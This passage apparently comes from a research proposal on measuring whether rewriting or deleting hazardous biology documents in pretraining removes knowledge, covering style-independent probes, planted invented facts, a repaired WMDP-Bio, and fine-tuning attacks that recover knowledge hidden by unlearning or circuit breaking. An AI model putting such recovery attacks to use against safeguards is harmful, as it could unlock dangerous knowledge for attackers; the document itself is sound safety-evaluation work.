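This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the biographies were artificial and the models trained on them hundreds of times, whereas a language model may train on an obscure paper only once. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in a follow-up with billion-parameter models and 20 million invented people, but that doesn't show how much one or two rewrites would matter in web text. Common facts already appear there in many wordings, so rewriting should have the largest effect on facts that only one or two documents contain.

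### Facts that come with a warning

There's no obvious reason why a model would learn less from a claim because the text calls it dangerous. A warning about corvaline doesn't help a model predict "61" after "corvaline sets at", so the model still has to learn the number. The warning doesn't cast doubt on the number either, and arguably implies that it's correct, since a recipe that fails wouldn't need a warning.

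Calling a claim false is different, because a careful reader would then reject it. Language models don't reliably do so. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. The paper's analysis suggests that the model produces the usual answer internally and then suppresses it, sometimes too weakly. The study put questions to already trained models, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from a training document that says corvaline does *not* set at 61 °C. But it gives some reason to suspect that the document would still strengthen the link between corvaline and 61.

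The surrounding text could still affect when a model uses what it has learned. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing small amounts of planted praise for one company or product over its rival, written as a chat transcript, labelled questions and answers, or plain text. When they tested the largest models in the same format as the planted text, each format increased the preference for the favoured side by 18 to 19 points. After the models were trained on ordinary chats and the questions were put in chat form, the increase was under 3 points. Chat training may have weakened the preference, or the models may have tied it to the original format. If warnings also tie knowledge to the format it was learned in, a model could know the setting temperature but give it only when the prompt resembles a cautious lesson.

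Comparing arms C and F would measure the effect of warnings at full scale, but a team could run a small pilot first. The team would invent 300 harmless facts and divide them into three groups. It would then train a partly trained model further on the first group as plain statements, the second with warnings that the information is dangerous, and the third with a note that the statement is false. It would train two more copies of the model on the same facts with the groups rotated, so that no treatment got the easier facts. If the models recalled the first two groups equally well, the team could expect the warnings themselves to have little effect and concentrate on which facts the rewrites keep.

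## Knowledge probes that do not depend on framing

The experiment's arms train on the same facts in different kinds of prose, so a test written in one kind favours whichever arm trained on it. For example, the untouched arm learns the setting temperature of corvaline from a chemist's note, while the faithful-rewrite arm learns it from a classroom lesson. A fair test has to detect the fact equally well in both models.

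### Two measures that can mistake style for ignorance

The simplest measure is loss on the original kind of document, or how badly each model predicts hazardous papers that none of the models trained on. A low loss requires knowledge, but only a few tokens in a paper state its findings. The rest are headings, stock phrases and citations, which a model trained on papers rewritten as lessons will probably predict worse whether or not it knows the chemistry. This would raise its average loss and make rewriting appear to have removed knowledge even if it had not.

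Rathi and Radford faced a version of this problem with loss masking. Because masking stops a model from learning to predict medical tokens, they describe loss as a somewhat "privileged" measure of that treatment, and they also gave their largest models exam questions and health questions. Rewriting raises the same problem because it directly changes the wording of flagged text.

The other measure is to ask questions and have a second model grade the answers. A model trained on lessons full of warnings might reply that the temperature depends on several things and that the user should consult an expert. A grader would mark that wrong, even if the model's parameters make "61" far more likely than "48". Grades also depend on how well a model can write about a subject. The judge that Rathi and Radford used found the token-filtered models' health answers three or four times less relevant and coherent,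 as well as less correct. One model attributed botulism to bullying and peer pressure, which shows that it doesn't know what botulism is. Free answers can therefore reveal missing knowledge, but their grades combine several abilities in one score.

Better instructions for the grader would help a bit. When O'Brien and colleagues graded answers to harmful requests, they told the grader to rate refusal, correctness and specificity separately and to ignore disclaimers. A team could do the same and report correctness only for the questions a model answered. This would remove outright refusals from the score, but vague answers would still lower it, and the questions the model answered may be easier than the ones it refused.

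### Comparing a true answer with a false one

A better test never asks the model to volunteer anything. It compares the probabilities of a true answer and a matched false one after exactly the same words. Call the text that leads up to the answer a *frame*. For a frame $f$,

$$d_f = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid f) - \log p(\text{false answer} \mid f)$$

The team then averages over $F$ frames written in different styles:

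$$D = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f} d_f$$

For corvaline, four frames might be:

- *Paper:* "Gelation of the corvaline resin occurred at"
- *Textbook:* "Corvaline is a resin with a setting temperature of"
- *Dialogue:* "'How hot does corvaline have to be?' asked Mia. 'It sets at"
- *Warning:* "Corvaline has hurt people, and nobody should make it. It sets at"

The subtraction removes most of the effect of style. The probability of "61" is the product of two things, how strongly the model expects a temperature at that point and how much of that expectation falls on 61:

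$$p(61 \mid f) = p(\text{a temperature} \mid f) \times p(61 \mid \text{a temperature}, f)$$

The first factor mostly reflects style, and it cancels because it's the same for "48". A difference of 0 means that the model assigns both answers the same probability. With natural logarithms, a difference of 2.3 means that it assigns the true answer ten times the probability of the other.

Suppose three models give these probabilities after the paper frame (all the numbers are invented):

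| Arm | Probability of "61" | Probability of "48" | Loss on "61" | Within-frame difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untouched | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 2.7 |
| B. Deleted | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.0 |
| C. Faithful rewrite | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.51 | 1.1 |

Loss can understate what a model has learned from rewritten documents. The model trained on faithful rewrites has a higher loss on text about corvaline than the model trained with those documents deleted. Yet it gives the correct number, "61", three times the probability of a wrong one, while the deletion model shows no preference for the correct number. The rewrite model's probability for "61" is low because it puts more probability on conversational words at that point, such as "about" or "roughly".

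The other frames might give these differences:

| Frame | A. Untouched | B. Deleted | C. Faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Textbook | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Dialogue | 1.4 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| Warning | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Mean | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The share of the filtering effect is the drop from rewriting divided by the drop from deleting. Using the loss on "61", the share is 114%, which would mean that rewriting removed more knowledge than deletion. Using the difference in the paper frame alone, it's 59%. Using the mean over four frames, it's about −5%, so rewriting has removed nothing. A test in the style of the original documents will tend to overstate how much rewriting removed, because it favours the untouched arm over the rewritten one.

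The mean can also mislead, because somebody trying to extract a fact needs only one frame that works. If the faithful-rewrite arm scored 2.6 in the warning frame and 0 in the other three, its mean would be 0.65. Rewriting would then seem to have achieved about two-thirds of the filtering effect, even though anyone who opened with a warning could still get the temperature. This is plausible because Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences mostly faded when the prompt's format changed. The team should therefore report each arm's highest-scoring frame next to the mean.

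The highest of several noisy scores is usually a bit too high. Even the deleted arm, which learned nothing, scores 0.1 in the textbook frame. To avoid this bias, the team can use half of the facts to find each arm's best frame, then report that frame's score on the other half.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose pretraining data with small experiments, contains the nearest published measures. One, the "margin", is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. It uses plain probabilities instead of logarithms, so the effect of style doesn't cancel. In the paper frame above, the margin would be 0.28 for the untouched arm and 0.02 for the rewritten one. Another measure divides the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed answers. The style factor cancels in this ratio, which carries the same information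 as $d_f$ when there are just two answers. Averaging over several frames is a further step, which a team should pilot on facts it knows a model has read.

### Choosing the false answer

The false answer should be the same kind of thing as the true one, about as long in tokens, and about as tempting to someone who doesn't know the fact. "60" would be a poor match for "61", because round numbers are more common in text. The deleted arm provides a check on the matching. If the facts appear nowhere in its training data, its differences should average close to zero, and an average far from zero means the answers are badly matched.

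*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to a method for studying models' internal workings, points out that the gap between the log probabilities of a right and a wrong answer can widen because the right answer became more likely or because the wrong one became less likely. The second case can look like a gain in knowledge. Using several false answers for each fact reduces this problem, as does reporting both log probabilities along with their difference.

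The team should also search every version of the corpus for the probe's false answers, including places where the text denies them. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes the models believe the claim. If a rewriting model added a remark that corvaline does *not* set at 48 °C, training on that text could make "48" more likely. The difference between the scores of the true and false answers would then shrink, and it would look as though rewriting had removed the fact.

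### Likelihood scores for small models

Likelihoods are also useful because small models do badly on ordinary tests. Rathi and Radford found that models below 1.8 billion parameters, even unfiltered ones, were too weak at multiple-choice questions to show whether filtering had worked. A model's probability for the right answer can rise well before that answer becomes its first choice. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora to test how well small models predict which of two corpora will produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Likelihood scores from small models could predict over 80% of the comparisons on benchmarks such as MMLU, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

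Glarou and Jaggi adopted a score of this kind for models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They give a model a question without answer options, compute the negative log probability of the correct answer's text, and average it over the answer's tokens. To reduce noise, they take the mean over four checkpoints from the last tenth of training and compare each with the unfiltered model at the same step, which any team could do with little extra effort.

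Their score is hard to interpret, however, because it does not compare correct answers with false ones. At about 1 billion parameters, filtering raised the loss on medical answers by 1.27, which makes each token of a correct answer about 3.6 times less likely. Applying RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal representations, to the filtered model brought the total increase to 4.69, or a factor of about 109. Yet the RMU model needed only about 1.5 times as much medical fine-tuning as the filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one. RMU probably made all medical answers less likely, whether right or wrong, and a comparison with false answers would have shown whether it did.

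*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that the probability of the correct answer improves very regularly with compute, but measures that compare it with the probability of wrong answers are harder to predict, because the latter fluctuates. Similarly, Magnusson and colleagues found that on five of their ten tasks, small models gave better predictions when scored by raw likelihood than by measures that penalise probability on wrong answers.

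One of the raw measures that did well adds together the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, so it can't distinguish knowledge from error. That doesn't matter much for choosing a corpus, since a model that assigns more probability to the right sort of answer is usually a better model. But it would make a comparison of deletion with rewriting unreliable, because the models in the two arms may favor different sorts of answer purely for reasons of style. I think the extra noise of a measure that separates correct from incorrect answers is worth accepting here, and a team can reduce it by testing more facts.

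### Repairing a multiple-choice benchmark

A new probe can't entirely replace WMDP-Bio, because it is a public benchmark whose results can be compared with earlier work. But many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

To find the guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three large models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 14% of the questions. Instead, all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 (32%), so they were probably using the same cues. The researchers set those 405 aside as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as the robust set. One of the three models had a reported knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release, so that model is less likely to have memorised the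 answers.

The cloze set starts again from the full benchmark. It leaves out 197 questions that make no sense unless the reader can see all the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and keeps 1,076. The model runs once with each of the four answers to a question, and is counted as correct if it gives the right answer the highest probability after a correction for length.

The scores on the 405 shortcut questions are odd:

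| Model | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Filtering lowered the scores on these questions by 24 and 17 points, more than on the robust set. The scores shouldn't have changed much if the questions tested only exam technique, so perhaps some of them are guessable only by a model that has knowledge of the subject. Suppose the options are "It makes marmalade set", "It turns sugar into salt", "It stops oranges growing pips" and "It dissolves glass jars". Anybody who has made jam can pick the first one without reading the question. Three large models with broad knowledge could have done the same with biology, in which case the 405 questions include some real tests of knowledge.

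It makes sense to report scores on shortcut questions and robust questions separately, because a rewrite that keeps only a document's vocabulary could help a model guess the answers to shortcut questions. If the model trained on rewritten documents beat the model trained with those documents deleted by ten points on shortcut questions but did no better on robust ones, I'd suspect familiarity with the vocabulary rather than knowledge of particular facts.

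The format of the questions matters as much as the choice of questions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. It scored 52% on the robust multiple-choice questions, compared with 43% for their unfiltered model, but both models scored 36% on the cloze questions. Multiple-choice tests seem to partly measure skill at comparing options.

Cloze scoring doesn't solve the framing problem by itself, because every item is still written as an exam question. But a team could adapt the 1,076 items by rewriting each question four ways, as a sentence from a paper, a textbook, a dialogue and a lesson with a warning. It would keep the four answers and compute the difference in score between the right answer and each wrong one within each frame. The wrong answers won't be perfectly matched to the right one, since the benchmark's writers didn't choose them for that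 purpose.

### Practice at taking the test

A model might also fail a multiple-choice test because it has rarely seen one. Deletion could cause this by removing exam papers along with research papers. O'Brien and colleagues ruled this out for two of their models, which gained almost the same amount from extra practice (2.07 points for the unfiltered model and 1.96 for the weakly filtered model).

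They had sensibly made this result more likely by including over 28 million documents from a collection of instructions and answers, many of them in multiple-choice form, in their models' annealing text. Models without that preparation can gain far more. When Rathi and Radford gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models similar practice, with about 122,000 examples, accuracy on held-out questions of the same types rose from 23% to 66%.

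This check matters even more in a rewriting experiment than in a filtering one. Documents rewritten as lessons and conversations are full of questions followed by answers, so the faithful-rewrite arm gets practice that the deleted arm doesn't. The team should give every arm the same extra training on harmless multiple-choice questions unrelated to the flagged subject, and then test again. If the faithful-rewrite arm gains two points and the deleted arm gains eight, six points of the original gap between them came from familiarity with the test format.

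In O'Brien and colleagues' check, the extra training lowered MMLU scores by two to three points and raised scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, by eight to ten. The team should therefore use the original models for all its other measurements.

### Planting invented facts

No scoring method can show whether a model learned a real fact from the flagged documents, learned it from a document that the filter missed, or worked it out from general biology. Planted facts, which are invented claims, avoid this problem. The team inserts them into flagged documents a known number of times before deleting or rewriting those documents, so a model can learn them only from the documents or their rewrites.

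Two papers offer good precedents for this. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes injecting invented passages during pretraining, then testing the model with paraphrased sentences that contain exactly the same facts and end on the same target words. These paraphrases are almost exactly the frames needed for a within-frame comparison. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a language model spread each set of invented facts over 200 to 300 short texts, such as forum replies and advertisements. Five four-choice questions that never appeared in the corpus tested each fact. The wrong options were meant to be as plausible as the right one to anyone who hadn't read the fact, and clearly wrong to anyone who had.

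For the seven arms, the procedure could go like this:

1. Invent several hundred harmless claims of the kinds that the audit counts: names, quantities, the order of steps, and explanations.
2. Write two or more equally plausible answers for each claim and pick the true one at random. In half of the seeds, swap the true and false answers, in every arm alike. Any general liking for one number over another then cancels out.
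3. Insert each claim into flagged documents on a suitable subject, in different words each time. Check that the invented names appear nowhere else in the corpus.
4. Delete or rewrite the documents with the planted claims in place, then audit how many survived.
5. Keep some invented claims out of the corpus altogether. Every arm should score about zero on them.

The probe frames should use wording that appears in none of the arms' training data. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that word-for-word memory of a source transfers less well to restated facts, so a test that reused the original sentences would overstate what the arm trained on the unedited documents knows.

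The number of insertions matters because models often fail to learn a claim they read only once. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) compares injecting knowledge once with injecting it in ten paraphrases. Single injections did worse, and for models at the end of pretraining, the log probability of the injected knowledge finished lower than it started. With only one insertion per fact, the untouched arm might learn nothing, and there would be no filtering effect from which to calculate a share.

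*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* finds that performance stops improving after about 20 exposures to the same text and then drops sharply, while with paraphrases it keeps improving until about 40. This advantage appeared only in models of at least 7 billion parameters (at 1 billion, paraphrasing slightly hurt performance), and it nearly disappeared with larger batches, which mix in more general text at each step. I wouldn't rely on any single number, but a team could divide its facts into groups planted 1, 10, 50 and 200 times and see how many repetitions its own models need to start learning them.

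Those groups also let the team separate how often rewriting drops a fact from how well the remaining rewrites teach it. Suppose the team plants a fact in 50 documents and the audit finds it in 38 of the rewrites. The scores of the untouched arm's four groups give a rough curve of knowledge against exposure. If the curve predicts a difference of 1.5 for 38 exposures and the rewritten arm scores 1.5, those 38 rewrites taught the fact as well as the originals did, and the only loss came from the 12 that dropped it. A score of 2.0 would mean that each rewrite that kept the fact taught it better than an original did.

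Planted facts have two limits. First, the setting temperature of an imaginary resin doesn't look dangerous, so a rewriting model may keep a planted detail where it would have omitted a real one. Placing the claims in documents that describe the substance as hazardous might help, but the audit should still compare how often planted and real details survive rewriting. Second, planted facts are isolated, whereas real hazardous knowledge is connected to the other biology in the training data, which could make real knowledge easier to learn or infer. Planted facts give the cleaner comparison, and the repaired WMDP-Bio questions test whether its result holds for real knowledge. If the two disagree, the audit's survival figures are the first place to look for the reason.

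### Measuring what each treatment costs

A treatment that removed all hazardous knowledge along with half of biology would do well on every test described so far. The same probes can measure this loss if the team also uses them to test for knowledge the model should have.

The most relevant harmless facts are in the flagged documents themselves. The corvaline note includes the advice to rinse splashes with cool water, which the deleted arm never reads. The team can plant harmless facts like this in the same documents as the hazardous ones and the same number of times. The benefit of rewriting is then the part of deletion's damage that it avoids:

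$$\text{benign knowledge saved} = \frac{R_{\text{rewritten}} - R_{\text{deleted}}}{R_{\text{untouched}} - R_{\text{deleted}}}$$

where *R* is the score on harmless facts. Suppose the untouched arm gets 60% of them right, the deleted arm 30% and the selective-rewrite arm 54%. Rewriting has saved 24 of the 30 points, or 80%. If the same arm also achieved 90% of the filtering effect on hazardous facts, that would be a strong argument for selective rewriting. A faithful rewrite might save 100% of the harmless facts and 100% of the dangerous ones, which is no better than leaving the documents alone.

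The next thing to test is harmless knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which general benchmarks measure poorly. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine raised the loss on general exam answers by just 0.03, but it raised the loss on biology answers by 0.44. Removing medical tokens, which sounds more precise, raised the biology loss even more, by 1.01.

O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU for the same reason. One part covers 53 of the 57 topics, most of them far from the subject of the deleted text, though they include anatomy and college medicine. The other covers high-school and college biology, which a model should still know after the deletion. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because those topics overlap with WMDP-Bio, so a low score on them could mean either that the deletion worked or that it damaged knowledge the model should have kept.

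That leaves few questions about the knowledge most at risk. The high-school and college biology sets contain only 454 questions in total, and most are more basic than the papers a filter deletes. A team would do better to write its own questions from harmless papers in neighbouring fields, such as plant viruses or food microbiology, and put them into the same four frames as the hazardous questions.

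## Fine-tuning as a test of what is left

Fine-tuning helps show whether a model that scores badly on questions about corvaline lacks the knowledge or seldom uses it. If the model's parameters store the fact that corvaline sets at 61 °C, a little fine-tuning should get the model to state it, perhaps even if the training text is unrelated to resins. If the model never learned the temperature, unrelated text can't supply it, so the fine-tuning data would have to include it.

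*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a result from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues. After RMU unlearning, a model answered 29.9% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly. After further training on just five examples of material that the unlearning was meant to preserve, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to its score of 64.4% before unlearning. Five such examples could hardly teach a model the answers to some 400 more biology questions, so it must have retained most of them through the unlearning.

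There is an exact way to say that a fact is absent. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask whether the parameters would be predictably different if the answer had been different. Write θ for the finished model's parameters and *Y* for the true answer, which might be 61 or 48. The model holds no information about the answer if

$$I(\theta; Y) = 0$$

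where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could guess. It suits planted facts well, since their true answers are random and differ between training runs. If models trained on "61" come to prefer 61 after fine-tuning on something else, and models trained on "48" come to prefer 48, the parameters must have stored the answer.

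### What each expectation predicts

If rewriting preserves hazardous knowledge, the model trained on faithful rewrites either uses that knowledge freely or ties it to the cautious style of the lessons. If rewriting drops the dangerous specifics, the model should behave like one trained with the documents deleted. Fine-tuning gives different results in each case:

| What the rewrites did | Score before fine-tuning | After training on unrelated text | After training on other hazardous facts |
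|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the facts, which the model uses freely | Close to the untouched arm | Little change | Still close to the untouched arm |
| Kept the facts, which the model ties to a cautious style | Low | Rises | Rises well above the deleted arm |
| Dropped the facts | Close to the deleted arm | Little change | Rises no more than the deleted arm |

The middle row describes the most dangerous outcome for a developer who plans to release the weights. The model would appear safe on a knowledge test at release, but an attacker with no expertise in the subject could recover the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning on ordinary text.

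*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gives some support to the reasoning behind the table. It compares unlearned models with models retrained without the unwanted data. Unlearned models that seemed to have forgotten the data differed internally from the retrained models more than independently retrained models differed from each other. The leftover traces also made the information faster to recover. The deleted arm allows the same comparison here because it is also trained without the unwanted data.

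### Ten thousand steps on hazardous papers

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest attack of this kind on filtered models. They fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models for two passes through the WMDP biology papers, a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice by updating all its parameters and twice with low-rank updates, which train a small add-on and leave the original parameters fixed. The longest attack in the ten earlier papers they compared stopped at 3,000 steps and trained on one example at a time, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on 16 at a time.

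They compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that developers apply after pretraining. It trains low-rank add-ons in several layers of the model to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text. It also trains them to move that activity on hazardous text in a direction unrelated to its original one, so that the model can no longer process the text properly. The model had already trained on the hazardous documents before circuit breaking, which interferes with how it uses what it learned from them.

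Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking looked slightly better than filtering as a safeguard on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings as in the attack. The protection circuit breaking gave quickly disappeared, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents it from forming.

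The filtered models were also the most resistant to fine-tuning on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues describe the advantage over circuit breaking as more than tenfold. Another safeguard did better in only one of their tampering tests, which perturbed the model's internal activity instead of retraining it. Adding WikiText to the hazardous papers did not strengthen the attack.

A higher benchmark score after fine-tuning on the WMDP papers would be ambiguous. Those papers include the sources of the benchmark's questions, so a model can learn answers from them as well as recover answers it already has. WikiText contains very little about dangerous pathogens, so a higher score after fine-tuning on it would point to stored knowledge.

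O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training text is the likelier bottleneck, because the creators of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and truly dangerous text would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting such text protects the public only if the model lacks the knowledge. If faithful rewrites leave the facts in the model, an attacker can bring them out by fine-tuning on harmless text, such as an encyclopedia.

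### Catching up in three steps

A result from Glarou and Jaggi seems to contradict this. They used medicine as the proxy for dangerous knowledge and deleted the documents that were most medical, which held 20% of the corpus's tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and measured *tokens to recovery*, the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs to predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model does.

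One group of models also went through RMU after pretraining. For another group, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to take one step of gradient ascent on the deleted documents. This method, which they call suppression, added only about 2% to the computation.

| Parameters | Documents deleted | Deleted, then RMU | Deleted, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M tokens | 0.17M | 0.39M |
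| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.17M | 0.47M |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.16M | 1.58M |
| 1,030 million | 0.10M | 0.15M | 2.09M |

Filtering alone seems to give almost no protection by this measure. The largest filtered model caught up after 0.1 million tokens, about one three-thousandth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used. Each fine-tuning step contained 40,960 tokens, so the filtered models needed two or three steps. With suppression, the largest model needed about 51 steps.

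The size of that improvement is uncertain, because a one-step difference in the filtered model's result changes the ratio a good deal. Suppression would be 17 times as resistant if that result were exactly three steps, and over 25 times as resistant if it were exactly two. Glarou and Jaggi varied the order of the fine-tuning text but pretrained each model only once, so we also don't know how much the result depends on chance in pretraining.

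The suppression results show why a model's score before fine-tuning can't predict how long recovery will take. Optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters, keep a running record of recent updates. When Glarou and Jaggi made suppression and ordinary training share that record in a 113-million-parameter model, its loss on medical text was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when the records were separate. Despite this gap, the two models needed 1.62 and 1.66 times as much fine-tuning to recover as a filtered model. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

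### Why both results can be right

The experiments differ in scale and subject, but probably most importantly in how they measure recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answers factual questions correctly.

A few training steps can make a model much better at predicting papers without teaching it many facts, because it adapts to their style. Both groups of models had trained on educational web pages, so PubMed's style was probably fairly new to all of them. But the target was the unfiltered model's loss before any fine-tuning, so only the filtered model had a chance to adapt to the style.

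Adapting to the style of the text could let a filtered model reach the target loss without gaining any medical knowledge. The largest filtered model started with a loss on PubMed text 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. Suppose the two losses were 2.71 and 2.50 (only the gap is real), and that adapting to the style lowers either one by 0.30. After a few steps, the filtered model's loss would be 2.41, already below the target of 2.50. The same fine-tuning would lower the unfiltered model's loss to 2.20, so the gap would still be 0.21.

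Glarou and Jaggi's own results favour this explanation. For their three smaller sizes, they also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions at the moment when each model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. These are the figures for 521 million parameters, as increases over the unfiltered model:

| Treatment | Loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Same loss once PubMed text had recovered |
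|---|---|---|
| Documents deleted | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Deleted, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Deleted, with suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The filtered model met one criterion for recovery, but its medical answers were still as bad as before, or slightly worse. The RMU model had started out worse than the filtered one, and fine-tuning closed most of that gap. Fine-tuning apparently undid RMU's suppression but did not supply the knowledge withheld by deleting documents.

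These figures aren't a pure measure of knowledge either. The filtered model's loss on biology answers also rose, from 0.42 to 0.66 above the unfiltered model's. Training on papers seems to make exam answers in general less likely, which could hide a small gain in medical knowledge. Comparing true and false answers would have cancelled much of that effect.

Scale seems less likely to explain the conflict. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had nine times as many parameters as their smallest, but its filtered version needed slightly fewer tokens to recover. If larger filtered models were much more resistant by this criterion, we would expect some sign of it across that range. Subject could matter more. Medicine is broad and overlaps with ordinary writing about health, so a filtered model may already have most of the vocabulary. The specialised virology that O'Brien and colleagues removed is much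 rarer.

A fairly small experiment could test the criterion first. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so a team could fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered models on hazardous papers for a few hundred steps. After each of the early steps, the team would record the loss on unseen papers and the accuracy on cloze questions. If the filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss before fine-tuning within a few steps but still couldn't answer the questions, the criterion would explain most of the disagreement.

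If the filtered model's loss stayed high for thousands of fine-tuning steps, the team would have to examine the effects of model size and the subject removed. It could train three models with 1 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, all from the same corpus. At each size, it would remove medicine from the first model's training data, remove specialised virology from the second's, and leave the third's unfiltered for comparison. Applying both criteria to every model would show whether size or subject mattered. For the factual criterion, the team would need to test the smaller models by comparing the log-probabilities of true and false answers.

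### Training on half of the facts

Tokens to recovery would be a poor main measure for comparing rewriting with deletion. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time has no natural baseline, because a given number of steps doesn't show whether the information was hidden or gone. The deleted arm provides a baseline here, but slower learning still doesn't prove that a model knows less. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models were harder to teach than the filtered ones, although both had trained on the same filtered corpus. A model trained on rewritten lessons might also take longer to adapt to scientific papers simply because it had trained on fewer of them, and so seem more resistant even if it had retained every fact.

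Deeb and Roger avoid these problems by dividing a collection of unrelated facts into two sets, fine-tuning the model on one, and testing it on the other. The facts in the second set don't follow from those in the first, so the training can't teach them and can only make the model more willing or able to produce what it already stores.

They tried this on Llama 3 8B with several sets of questions, including one about the years of twentieth-century events. After applying an unlearning method, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. They summarised the results as

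$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the untouched questions. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested. Most of the facts had been there throughout.

Two controls make the test more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger built a model known to contain hidden facts. They taught it the birth years of invented people until it scored 98%, then trained different layers to suppress some of those years, which lowered its score on them to 35%. Fine-tuning raised that score back to 83%. In the second, they fine-tuned a model that had never seen the birth years. Its best score on the years not used in fine-tuning was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

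Later work found that this kind of leakage can be worse. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors, then tested it on questions about other invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before these people were invented, so it couldn't have known anything about them, but its accuracy on the test questions still rose significantly. The questions must have shared some pattern, perhaps in how their creators wrote the right and wrong options. Without a control, such a rise would look like the return of hidden knowledge.

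The deleted arm is the ideal control for the rewritten arm because it was never trained on the planted facts. Its improvement on the untouched set therefore measures what the fine-tuning teaches by accident. If the rewritten arm improves more than that, the extra improvement indicates stored knowledge.

The procedure could go like this:

1. Divide the planted facts at random into two halves, A and B, and keep a small third set for choosing the fine-tuning settings.
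2. Write new text that states only the facts in A. The original documents won't do, because the chemist's note might contain one fact from A and another from B.
3. Fine-tune a copy of every arm's model on this text, and another copy on harmless encyclopedia articles.
4. Test both copies on the facts in B, in all the frames used for the earlier probes.
5. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every fact has a turn in the untouched set.

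Facts about the same substance can go in different halves if the team drew each answer at random, because knowing that corvaline needs oyster shell then doesn't help predict its setting temperature. Real biology questions are much harder to divide. Deeb and Roger had to remove WMDP questions that relied on the same information, and they note that the method won't work for general skills such as programming.

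The models should also learn the facts during pretraining. When Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to facts that a model had learned only in fine-tuning, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three methods. A pilot that taught the facts through fine-tuning might therefore make hidden knowledge look as if it had been removed.

### A worked example

Suppose the team tests the untouched facts with four-option questions. The results might be as follows, with all the numbers invented:

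| Arm | Before fine-tuning | After encyclopedia text | After training on the other half of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58% | 58% | 64% |
| Deleted | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| Faithful rewrite | 35% | 48% | 57% |

Before fine-tuning, rewriting lowers the score by 23 points and deletion lowers it by 33, so rewriting seems to achieve about 70% of deletion's effect. Fine-tuning on the encyclopedia text then raises the rewritten arm's score by 13 points and leaves the deleted arm's score unchanged. Since the encyclopedia text contains nothing about corvaline, those 13 points must come from facts the model had already stored.

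Training on the other half of the facts raises the deleted arm by 6 points, through practice with the questions or some pattern in the answers. The rewritten arm gains 22 points. The excess is

$$(57 - 35) - (31 - 25) = 16 \text{ points}$$

and the share of the filtering effect falls to

$$\frac{64 - 57}{64 - 31} \approx 21\%$$

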